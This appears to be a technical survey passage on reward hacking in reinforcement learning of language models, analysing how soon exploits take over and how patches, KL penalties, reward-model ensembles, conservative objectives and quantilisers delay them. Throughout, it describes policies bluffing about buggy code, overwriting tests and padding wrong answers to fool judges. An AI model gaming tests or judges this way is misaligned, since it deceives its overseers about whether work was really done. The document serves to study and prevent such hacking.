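Just below the threshold, the outcome depended on whether the model's honest attempts improved before bluffing replaced them. When the reward for honest answers on the logic puzzles was 5% below the threshold, the model bluffed more and more at first. But it also got better at the honest task, and all four runs recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty. In four control runs, honest answers received random rewards with the same average as at the start, so getting better didn't increase the reward, and the model ended up bluffing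 in all four.

In runs just above the threshold, the model also moved towards bluffing at first. Many of the functions were correct, and training the model to say so made it more likely to say the same about buggy ones. This effect faded once its answers about the correct functions had stabilized. In the code experiments, honesty fell nearly to zero before it recovered. If time to exploit is measured to the point where bluffs first reach half of the answers about buggy functions, such a run would count as a takeover even though the model ended up honest. Anyone who reports a takeover should therefore also say whether it lasted.

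A generous reward for honesty early in training can prevent some of the damage. On the harder logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model with a reward for valid proofs alone, then switched to a reward for honesty below the original threshold. The model stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. When it trained with the lower reward from the start, it fell to between 4% and 15%, and was at most 47% honest after 160 steps. But too large a reward for honesty also causes errors. At three times the threshold, both code models called about half of the correct functions buggy.

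### Patching one exploit at a time

Exposure also explains why fixing a single loophole can help so little. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the exploit that had taken over, time to exploit increased by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in another. In two more runs, they blocked the exploit that the judge accepted most often, which was not the one the policy had learned. The policy still learned the same exploit as before.

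Suppose an environment has three exploits, with exposures of 5, 4 and 0.1. The line that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their onsets puts the first exploit's onset at about step 54. Fixing that exploit would delay onset only to about step 68, when the second would appear. Fixing the second as well would delay onset to about step 3,000, if the line holds for an exposure that low. How much a fix delays onset depends on the exposure of the next exploit, so the first few fixes may delay it very little.

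Developers of large models must make many such fixes. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a technical report on training a system of AI agents, counts 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during a single run, although some of these repaired broken tasks. One coding environment had revealed the names of hidden tests, and another had left the correct fix in the project's version history. The developers had audited the environments before training, but they describe the run as the real test.

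Patches can also miss the flaw that makes an exploit possible. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) extended training to 100 rounds in simulated rule systems, such as those for pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, and added patches along the way. New loopholes kept accumulating. Many patches blocked the wording of an exploit but not its mechanism, so the policy could comply with the new text and still use the same mechanism.

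A broader fix can achieve more. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that retrained a judge model on a set of fake answers it had wrongly accepted. Over ten runs, the average number of wrongly accepted answers during training fell from 655 to 42. Retraining also prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. A new search still found fake answers that the retrained judges accepted about 9% to 31% of the time.

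### What a clean run leaves open

None of Lyu and colleagues' three main runs without fake answers in the fine-tuning reached onset. In an earlier count, only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 answers belonged to any of the 14 families. Even if a judge accepted every one, the exposure would be 256 × 19 ÷ 174,760, or about 0.028 rewarded exploits per step. If onset takes about 400 rewarded exploits, as in the other runs, it could come after step 14,000. The fitted line, which allows for reinforcement along the way, puts it at about step 11,200. A 300-step run without onset therefore gives little evidence about whether the policy would eventually exploit the judge.

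Both figures are extrapolations to an exposure about 70 times lower than that of any exploit that came first in the main runs. The exploit might never take over, because honest training could erase it between rare rewards. There is a hint of this in the main runs, where no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 reached onset, although the fitted line puts onset at about step 185 for an exposure of 1.5. This may be because an exploit needs a minimum exposure to spread, or because stronger exploits took over first.

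The delay could also be much shorter in another model. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against one of the same judges, without teaching it any fake answers. The judge's scores rose far above those of GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a stand-in for the true reward, because the policy had learned to pass with a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish. The gap began to open at around step 450, so a 300-step run would have looked free of the exploit.

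The same policy never exploited the untrained version of that judge, although the judge accepted many fake answers when Huang and colleagues tested it directly. They suspect the policy was too weak to find the flaw and warn that a stronger one might. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes other exploits that emerged without seeding, such as one against a logic checker that began around step 250. In another case from the survey, faulty code tests accepted some incorrect programs, but the problem did not grow over 800 steps.

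Sampling the starting policy can reveal more about a known exploit than a short training run, and it takes far fewer answers. If an exploit is absent from 4,000 answers, we can be 95% confident that its propensity is below 0.075%, so its exposure is at most 0.19 with 256 rollouts a step. If the fitted line holds for the model in question, onset would then come no earlier than about step 1,500, give or take a factor of two. Those 4,000 answers are about 5% of the number the policy produces in 300 training steps.

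That estimate covers only exploits that somebody has thought to look for. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on another large model, describes using a separate AI agent to search the training environments for weaknesses. The agent found many exploits that the developers had not seen during training and that their existing safeguards did not cover. The developers kept fixing the environments until the agent could find no more exploits.

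## What a KL penalty does to the delay

A KL penalty increases as an answer becomes more common than it was in the reference policy, so exploits that were rare there face the largest penalty as they take over. A strong enough penalty prevents an exploit from taking over, while a weaker one only delays it, often by very little.

### How far an exploit can spread

With the penalty, training maximises

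E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

Here E[r] is the average proxy reward, π is the policy in training and π₀ is the reference policy. KL(π‖π₀) is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the answers the policy produces, measured in nats. An answer that has become ten times as common as under the reference policy adds a penalty of β × ln 10, or about 2.3β, each time the policy gives it.

Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture, derives the policy that maximises this objective:

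π ∝ π₀ × exp(r/β)

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The rescaling cancels out when we compare two answers. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, points out that the ratio of their final probabilities is the ratio of their starting probabilities times exp(reward difference/β).

Suppose an exploit starts with probability p₀ and earns Δ more reward than anything else the policy does. At the optimum,

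odds of the exploit = starting odds × exp(Δ/β)

If an exploit has a propensity of one in a million and a Δ of 1, then with β at 0.2 its odds grow 148-fold and it ends up in 0.015% of answers. With β at 0.1, its odds grow 22,000-fold and it reaches 2%. With β at 0.05, they grow 485 million-fold and it reaches 99.8%. The exploit can reach half of the answers only if β is below Δ/ln(1/p₀), which is about 0.072.

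Because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the propensity, a developer doesn't need to know the propensity accurately. If the exploit is 100 times as common as the developer thinks, preventing takeover requires a coefficient only 50% higher.

### How long takeover takes

The optimum doesn't tell us how soon the policy gets there. The simplest model of the timing is natural-gradient training, an idealised method in which an answer's log-odds (the logarithm of its odds) rise at a rate that depends on its reward but not on how rare it is. If ℓ is the exploit's log-odds and ℓ₀ is their starting value, then

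dℓ/dt = η(Δ − β(ℓ − ℓ₀))

where η is the learning rate and t is the number of steps. Without a penalty, ℓ rises steadily. With one, the rise slows as the exploit spreads, and it stops at ℓ₀ + Δ/β, the same optimum as before. Takeover happens when ℓ reaches zero, at

t = −ln(1 − βL/Δ) ÷ (ηβ)

where L is the distance to cover, about ln(1/p₀). The table gives the results for two exploits, with Δ at 1 and η at 0.1. They are calculations, not measurements.

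| β | Final share, exploit starting at 1 in 1,000,000 | Takeover step | Final share, exploit starting at 1 in 1,000 | Takeover step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 138 | 100% | 69 |
| 0.01 | Nearly 100% | 149 | Nearly 100% | 72 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 235 | Over 99.9% | 85 |
| 0.07 | 62% | 488 | 99.9% | 94 |
| 0.1 | 2% | Never | 96% | 117 |
| 0.2 | 0.015% | Never | 13% | Never |

A KL coefficient of 0.05 delays the rarer exploit by 70% but the more common one by only 23%. The penalty therefore delays least the exploits that would take over first without it. The delay is extremely sensitive to the coefficient near the threshold above which the exploit never takes over. The rarer exploit takes over at step 488 with a coefficient of 0.07, at about step 728 with 0.072, and never with 0.073.

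In this model, the penalty doesn't change what the policy learns on the way to takeover. After t steps without a penalty, the policy is proportional to π₀ × exp(ηt·r), which is the formula for the penalised optimum with ηt in place of 1/β. A run with β at 0.1 therefore ends with the policy that an unpenalised run has at step 100, after passing through the same policies more slowly. If both runs reach takeover, they have the same honest skill when they do. A penalty below the threshold therefore only slows training, while one above it is equivalent to stopping early.

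The penalty still has a practical advantage over stopping early, because the policy stays where it is however long the run continues. But the developer has to choose the right coefficient instead of the right stopping step, which is no easier without knowing the exploit's propensity and reward.

### Growth from a rare start

In the simplest model of GRPO by Rad and colleagues, a rare exploit grows much more slowly than under natural-gradient training because the policy so seldom produces it. With the penalty added, that model's equation is the one above with the right-hand side multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the exploit's current share. The threshold stays the same, but a penalty too weak to prevent takeover hardly delays it, because nearly all of the delay passes while the exploit is close to its starting probability, where the penalty is weakest. For the one-in-a-million exploit, a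 coefficient of 0.05 lengthens the delay by about 6%, compared with 70% under natural-gradient training, and a coefficient of 0.07 lengthens it by about 8%, compared with 250%.

Neither calculation includes the wait for the exploit to first appear, which the penalty does not change at the starting policy. For the one-in-a-million exploit, that wait averages about 3,900 steps at 256 rollouts a step, far longer than the 97 steps that a coefficient of 0.05 adds in the table.

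An idealised model can still predict the direction of training correctly, though its timing is less likely to be right. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives the growth of hacking for exact gradients, then finds the same growth with sampled GRPO. The hacked share rose from 56% to 98% on average over five runs.

### The coefficients that experiments use

Wong and colleagues' overwrite exploit earned 3 points more than an honest failure and started with a propensity of 0.09%, so its threshold coefficient is about 0.43, more than 400 times the 0.001 used in their baseline runs. Under the natural-gradient formula, the baseline penalty would have delayed a takeover at step 90 by about a tenth of a step.

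Other tests of reward hacking use similarly small coefficients. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses 0.001. Deng and colleagues also use 0.001 by default, and 0.01 in some runs. In their environment, which has the same rewards, even 0.01 should lengthen the delay by only about 1%.

These comparisons are rough because the effect of a given β depends on the training recipe. When GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, a single passing answer in a group of 16 scores 4.1 standard deviations above the failures, but the gap is only 2 if half the answers pass. Doubling every reward doesn't change either gap. If the penalty is added after this step, it is weighed against the normalised gap rather than the 3 points, and the threshold for Wong and colleagues' exploit would be nearer 0.29.

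The way the code estimates the divergence can matter even more. Developers calculate it from the probabilities of the tokens that the policy samples. One of the estimators that Lambert lists, k₃, adds π₀/π − 1 − ln(π₀/π) for each token. Its average is correct, but if the code puts it directly into the training loss, its average gradient is that of KL(π₀‖π), the divergence with the two policies swapped. The swapped version penalizes the policy more for dropping old behaviors than for adding new ones. In a single choice between an exploit and everything else, the exploit would settle at a share of about 1 − β/Δ, however rare it was at first. With β at 0.1 and Δ at 1, that is 90% instead of 2%, and the threshold for takeover rises from 0.072 to 0.5. Readers of a paper therefore need to know which estimator it used and where the code applied it, as well as β.

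### When the honest answer scores just as well

In the LeetCode environment, a genuine solution earns as much as overwriting the tests, whereas the analysis so far has assumed that the exploit earns more than any other answer. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out in *Wrong the Same Way* that the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the starting odds between equally rewarded answers, whatever the value of β. Suppose the starting policy solves a problem 20% of the time and overwrites the tests 0.09% of the time. Overwrites would make up about 0.4% of the passing answers both before and after training. They would outnumber genuine solutions only on problems where they already did so before training.

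Real training doesn't end at this optimum. Wong and colleagues' trained model often overwrote the tests on problems it had also solved, which the optimum gives it no reason to do. Li and colleagues attribute such departures to the weights that all prompts share. They trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted one chosen wrong answer to each problem as well as the correct one. When the accepted wrong answer differed from problem to problem, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell from about 13% to 2.5%. When the accepted wrong answer was the same for every problem, that share averaged 16%, although individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. The difference disappeared when each problem had its own weights.

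Each problem that accepts the shared wrong answer makes it more likely on all the others, and each problem that rejects it makes it less likely. Shared weights therefore favour exploits like overwriting `run_tests()`, which works on every problem. In principle, a strong penalty could hold the policy closer to its starting odds. The calculation also shows why a penalty can help where the policy can already do the task. Honest solutions that start out more common than the exploit need a smaller increase in odds to become widespread, so they can spread at a coefficient that keeps the exploit rare.

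Having several exploits weakens the penalty somewhat. If 1,000 different texts are versions of the same hack and each has a starting propensity of one in a billion, their combined propensity is one in a million, and the threshold should be based on the combined figure. Using the propensity of a single text would give a threshold of 0.048 instead of 0.072. If a developer chose 0.06 on that basis, the hack would take over.

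### Why a KL budget is a weak guarantee

Developers can choose how far the policy may move instead of choosing β. Lambert describes how the first paper to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models set a target divergence and adjusted β automatically to reach it. Such a target may not limit hacking, because the average divergence can stay small even when one behaviour changes a lot.

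If a policy gives an exploit with probability a and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, its divergence is approximately

a × ln(a/p₀) + (1 − a) × ln(1 − a)

With a KL limit of one nat, the one-in-a-million exploit can grow to almost 10% of the model's outputs. With a limit of a tenth of a nat, it can reach 1.2%. A takeover requires 6.2 nats. More common exploits require less divergence to take over, and Wong and colleagues' exploit could do so at 2.8 nats.

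These distances are small. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the KL divergence from sampling n answers and keeping the best as ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of six answers moves the policy by 0.96 nats, and picking the best of 44 moves it by 2.8. A KL budget large enough to allow a modest improvement in quality also allows a good deal of hacking.

The automatic adjustment is also slow to react. In the version Lambert describes, β can change by at most 2% per update, so doubling it takes about 35 updates. When Lyu and colleagues blocked an exploit, another reached onset within 10 or 20 steps. At one update per step, the controller could have raised β by less than 50% in that time.

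*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the problem can be much worse if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very high score falls more slowly than exponentially as the score rises. In that case, some policy can reach any target reward within any KL budget above zero. The proof uses a policy whose probability of scoring above a high value t is raised to c/t. This adds about c to the average reward, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows.

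Suppose the reward for the starting policy's answers exceeds any value x above 1 with probability 1/x². One answer in a million then scores over 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time gains about 10 points or more in average reward, with a divergence of 0.08 nats from the starting policy. If it instead gave answers that score over a million, it would need only one in every 100,000 answers to make the same gain, and the divergence would be 0.00015 nats. Those scores may come entirely from errors in the reward, in which case the policy is no more useful than the one it started from.

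The proof doesn't apply to a reward with a fixed maximum, such as the 3.5 points in the LeetCode environment. Reward models may not meet its conditions either. Kwa and colleagues tested two of them on random text and on text from a language model, and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Giving the best of these 1% of the time would have meant a KL divergence of 13.35 nats for a gain of only about 0.02 in average reward. They prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty lets the true reward grow without limit, though they doubt that real errors are independent. Their theorems are about which policies exist, not whether training would find one or how long that would take.

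### More than early stopping?

The early-stopping result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* agrees with the natural-gradient model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the gold score in that experiment as rising roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence, then declining. At a given divergence, penalised runs had a higher proxy reward but no higher gold score, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that its result with the penalty could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, and the penalty was zero in all its other experiments.

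Newer experiments suggest that the KL penalty can do more. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares the penalty with two alternatives. One is the reference reset, which replaces the reference policy with the current one every few hundred steps. The other is gradient regularisation, which uses no reference policy. It is based on the idea that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change to the weights would lose most of the score. The method computes the gradient at the current weights and again a small step away, then uses the difference to steer training towards flatter peaks.

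The table gives results for Qwen2.5 models trained with three kinds of proxy reward. The reward-model rows show how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. The other rows show true accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Proxy reward | Model size | No constraint | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
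| Reward model | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| Reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Judge model | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | – | 41.0% |
| Judge model | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | – | 67.8% |
| Exact answer check | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | – | 56.2% |
| Exact answer check | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | – | 75.7% |

The reward-model rows are the best evidence against the early-stopping account. Ackermann and colleagues stopped all of these runs early, based on the win rate in training, and the runs with a KL penalty still finished four to nine points ahead of the unconstrained runs. If the penalty were only a way to stop sooner, the two groups should have been about equal. The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers tuned the penalty coefficient separately for each model size, and the unconstrained runs had no equivalent setting to tune.

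The KL penalty helped most in the judge-model rows. Without a constraint, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%; with the penalty, it rose to 55.5%. The coefficient was 0.05, 50 times the one in Wong and colleagues' runs, although the rewards were on a different scale. This is one run at one length, so the penalty may have prevented hacking or only delayed it past the end of the run. With an exact answer check, where there was little to exploit, the same penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by almost eight points.

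Gradient regularisation did best in every row, but the maths comparison may favour it, because the researchers did not tune the KL coefficient and used a higher learning rate for the runs with gradient regularisation. The paper acknowledges that the method could also fail on a reward with a broad, flat peak in the wrong place. An exploit that works the same way on every problem, such as overwriting `run_tests()`, might be such a peak, though nobody seems to have checked.

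The paper also reports wall time. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model and a reward model, runs with gradient regularisation stopped after 8.5 to 22 minutes in three repetitions, compared with 20 to 41 minutes for the KL penalty. Computing the extra gradient adds little time to a step. In another experiment, it raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. But the run times measure how quickly a run reached its stopping point, and the paper gives no onset or takeover times. In one judge-model run without a constraint, the size of the gradient increased as hacking began, so it might serve as an early warning.

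*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) suggests why methods like its own can beat a KL penalty. The penalty limits how far the policy moves and applies equally in every direction, while the paper's method suppresses only the updates for which the reward model is unreliable. In the paper's sweep of KL coefficients, higher values kept the policy closer to its starting point but reduced exploration. The paper's method reached the highest gold score at a moderate distance from that point.

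### What resetting the reference policy does

A reset returns the penalty to zero, so an exploit can become more likely before the penalty limits it again. Ackermann and colleagues show that the optimum after k rounds of training with coefficient β is the same as after one round with β/k. Each round multiplies the exploit's odds by exp(Δ/β).

In the natural-gradient model, a coefficient of 0.3 would keep the one-in-a-million exploit below 0.003% forever. If the developers reset the reference policy every 200 steps, the exploit takes over at about step 806, early in the fifth round. With resets, the penalty therefore delays takeover instead of preventing it. The delay is still nearly six times the 138 steps without a penalty, but for most of that time the exploit stays near its limit until the next reset.

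The measured true rewards are more favourable. On a summarisation task, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%. Two of the three other models also improved, by about 8 and 16 points, and the third hardly changed. A weaker fixed penalty and one that weakened over time both did worse than resets, although all three methods should have led to similar optima. The paper's explanation is that long rounds let the policy settle on flatter peaks, where the reward model is more accurate. If so, the optimum is a poor predictor of what happens during the run. The experiments measured average quality and did not track a particular hack, so they don't rule out a rare exploit taking over late in the run.

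### The missing measurement

No study found so far trains repeated runs at several KL coefficients and reports when hacking began at each. Deng and colleagues have takeover times for repeated runs, but don't break them down by coefficient. Other sweeps record only whether models hack. For example, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found that four models learned to hack at most of the three coefficients tested, which ranged from 0 to 0.02.

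*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* tests a wider range of coefficients, with five values from 0.001 to 0.5 in three simulated rule systems. Policies trained with the penalty found 67% to 73% of the known loopholes, compared with 70% without it. This fits the prediction that a KL penalty does little to delay discovery, but the evidence is weak. Each run had only ten rounds of six answers, so the policy had little time to drift and there was little drift to penalize. The study also didn't measure how often a policy used the loopholes it found. Increasing the points deducted for bad outcomes did delay the first successful loophole. Those deductions apply from the first answer, whereas the KL penalty has no effect until the policy has drifted.

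The LeetCode environment would suit the missing experiment. Ignoring normalisation, a coefficient of 0.2 should move a takeover from step 90 to about step 121 if the natural-gradient model is right, but only to about step 97 if rare exploits grow as Rad and colleagues' equation implies. Ten runs at each coefficient might be enough to distinguish these predictions, since takeovers in the first three published runs all fell between roughly steps 80 and 100. Testing coefficients of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 would also show whether takeovers stop occurring near the predicted threshold. At 8 to 12 GPU-hours a run, the fifty runs would take 400 to 600 GPU-hours.

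Interest in such an experiment may be fading, because developers of large models increasingly train without the penalty. Lambert names GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the recent models trained this way. His team found that a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for training agents to use a computer terminal, made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β to zero.

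## What conservative objectives do to the delay

In its simplest form, a conservative objective subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated reward:

training score = estimated reward − λ × uncertainty

Under a conservative objective, an exploit that depends on a scoring error should spread more slowly or not at all. The effect depends on how the objective measures uncertainty. An ensemble of reward models lowers the reward only when its members' scores differ, so it does nothing about an exploit that they all wrongly score highly. Value penalties and quantilisers hold back any answer that was initially rare, so they limit new skills as well as exploits.

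### Ensembles of reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared the mean of the five scores with two conservative rules, the minimum score and the mean minus λ times the variance. The table applies these rules to invented scores. An honest answer scores 1 with every model. An exploit scores 3 with each model it fools and −1 with any model it doesn't.

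| Rule | Exploit's lead over honest answers, four of five models fooled | Exploit's lead, all five fooled |
|---|---|---|
| One fooled model, no ensemble | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | 1.2 | 2 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | −0.08 | 2 |
| Minimum | −2 | 2 |

In the natural-gradient model without a KL penalty, the delay is inversely proportional to the exploit's lead. When one of the five models disagrees, taking the mean would therefore lengthen the delay by two-thirds, while the conservative rules would prevent the exploit from taking over. When all five overrate the exploit, none of the rules lengthens the delay.

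Standard GRPO may cancel the benefit of using the mean, because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. If all the other answers in a group score the same, an answer that leads them by 1.2 produces the same update as one that leads by 2. In that case, only a rule that removes the lead entirely would help.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules approximate one formula:

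conservative score = −β × ln(average of exp(−R/β))

Here R is a member's score. A very large β gives the mean score, and a very small one gives the minimum. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the KL coefficient as β. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula reduces to a shortcut, the mean minus variance/(2β). With five lopsided scores, the shortcut can be far off. For the exploit that fools four of the five models, a β of 0.1 gives −0.84 by the full formula and −10.6 by the shortcut, although no model scored it below −1. A variance estimated from five models also has a typical error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut for small ensembles because the alternatives are sensitive to outliers.

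Coste and colleagues tested the rules on a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, using a much larger reward model in place of the true reward. In some experiments they also flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the true reward never declined under either conservative rule, but it did decline under the mean when the labels were noisy.

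Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Over 3,000 steps, the conservative rules reduced it but eliminated it only with a KL coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final true reward. The threshold coefficient in the natural-gradient model is proportional to the exploit's lead, so the 20-fold difference would be expected if the ensemble had cut the lead to a twentieth. This is only one possible reading, because the experiment didn't follow any particular exploit, and the results don't show what would have happened after step 3,000.

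Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained model would share its mistakes, so they pretrained five language models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, like the ones Coste and colleagues used. On a summarisation task, the answers preferred by the pretraining ensembles beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the fine-tuning ensembles and 85.3% for single models.

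But even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. A policy trained to be helpful learned to write about half of its answers as lists, although only 8% of the answers in the preference data had that format. Summaries doubled in length. The ensemble led to the same errors as its individual members because they all extrapolated in the same direction once the policy's outputs fell outside the range of the data.

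### When the judges share an error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that comparing judges' scores cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates an answer by two points, the scores are the same as those for an answer that really is two points better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as a correct answer or a human check.

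Partly shared errors make an ensemble smaller than it looks. If the errors of J judges have an average correlation ρ, the ensemble is worth

J ÷ (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Afrin and Shihab found that four real judges were worth about 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. These estimates may be somewhat harsh, because another model stood in for the true reward and its own mistakes look like errors that all the judges share.

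Their analysis also gives a rough estimate of the delay. If errors follow a bell curve, the largest error among K answers grows with the square root of ln K. If a search of 100 answers would find an error with one judge, finding an error of the same size with an ensemble equivalent to 1.5 independent judges would take about 100^1.5, or 1,000, answers. With four independent judges, it would take about 100 million. Exploits may be far more common than a bell curve implies, which would shorten the search.

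The choice of rule mattered little in their own test, which used five judges to pick the best of 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. The minimum and the variance penalty each selected a correct answer for 13 problems, and the plain mean did so for 12. The model that produced the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a policy against four judges that estimated the probability that a maths answer was correct. The reward was the average logarithm of these probabilities, which is fairly conservative. If three judges give 99% and the fourth gives 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given 31%. The rewards rose more smoothly than with one judge, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had learned to pad wrong solutions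 with stock phrases that most of the judges accepted. In runs with a single judge, giving the judge the correct answer on 1% of the problems prevented most of the collapse. This fits the proof, since even a little outside evidence can expose errors the judges would never detect on their own.

Disagreement between judges can also be used to exclude an answer from training instead of lowering its score. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) dropped an answer from the GRPO update when two judges' scores differed by more than a set amount. On medical questions, the mean of the two judges scored 0.307, no better than the stronger judge alone. Dropping about 5% of the answers raised this to 0.347, slightly above the best single judge's 0.339. Such an update wouldn't directly reinforce an exploit that fools only one judge, but it wouldn't make the exploit rarer either, so the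 exploit could spread later if the second judge began to accept it. The filter would also miss a shared preference for long answers, and all four judges for which the paper reports lengths made the policy's answers much longer on average.

Conservative judges can also reject correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", and made the judges strict so that the models would learn to admit uncertainty. One judge gave Rome a 0.96 probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected the answer because the cut-off was 0.98. After 120 steps, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98% of the capitals of former states that it had known before training. It had not forgotten them, since it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". A majority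 vote of five judges was hardly better, and the two models stopped naming 85% and 95% of these capitals. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal the loss. A team that tested such a judge only for time to exploit might therefore mistake needless refusals for resistance.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) estimates a single reward model's uncertainty without comparing judges. It trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtracts the network's prediction error, which is large for unusual answers, from the reward. The paper tests this by picking the best of N answers, so the delay is the number of samples before accuracy falls. On school maths problems, accuracy with the reward model alone reached 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. With the correction, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still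 81.1% at 512.

On a set of harder reasoning tasks, the reward model's accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. With the correction, it fell less, from 18.5% to 11%. Ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical answer did best, ending at 22.1%. Much of the method's benefit may therefore come from preferring typical answers. The method would probably miss an exploit that looks typical, such as a polite closing sentence.

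### Penalties on poorly supported answers

Conservative Q-learning was developed for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed record of past actions and cannot try new ones. The Q-value of an action is the total reward expected after taking it. A network may greatly overestimate this for actions missing from the record, and the policy then chooses those actions because of the mistake. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lowers the values of actions the policy favours and raises those of recorded actions:

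loss = prediction error + α × (average Q-value under the policy − average Q-value in the record)

The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains why conservative objectives mostly lower the estimated values of unsupported actions, which are those missing from the training data. Minimizing prediction error keeps an action's estimated value near the observed reward, but only if the data contains that action.

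For a task with a single action, such as giving one answer, perfect learning would produce

Q-value = reward − α × (π/π₀ − 1)

where π is the answer's current probability and π₀ is its probability in the record. Averaged over the policy's answers, the reduction is α times a quantity called the χ² divergence, which matches the gap that *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes. An answer that has become 100 times as common loses 99α. Under a KL penalty it would lose only 4.6β.

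Under the value penalty, an exploit that starts with probability p₀ and gets Δ more reward than other answers stops spreading when its share reaches about p₀ × (1 + Δ/α). With Δ at 1 and α at 0.05, an exploit that starts at one in a million stops at 21 in a million, whereas a KL coefficient of 0.05 would let it reach 99.8%. But the value penalty limits honest solutions just as severely, so one that starts at 0.1% with the same reward advantage could reach only about 2%.

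The quality of the record therefore matters a great deal. In tests on simulated walking robots, *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that conservative Q-learning did worse as more of the record came from random behaviour. The method also treats the recorded rewards as correct. If the record includes a case where overwriting a test earned full marks, the network will learn that overwriting earns a high reward, and only the exploit's rarity in the record will limit its use.

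Conservative objective models apply the penalty to the scoring model instead. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) trains a model to predict how good a design is, while lowering its predictions for inputs that it is likely to overrate and an optimiser is likely to find. Scores stay too high if the penalty is too weak, and the optimiser can't move away from the data if it is too strong. The delay lasts until the search finds an overrated input that the training missed, and no formula gives a minimum length for the delay. The retrained judges in Gupta and Joshi's survey still accepted some newly found fake answers, which suggests that such inputs are hard to eliminate.

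### Quantilisers and the waiting-time floor

A quantiliser ranks the reference policy's outputs by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group. With q at 0.01, the quantiliser chooses from the best 1% of outputs, and with q at 1 it simply imitates the reference policy. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the property that matters for delay:

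probability of any output ≤ its probability under the reference policy ÷ q

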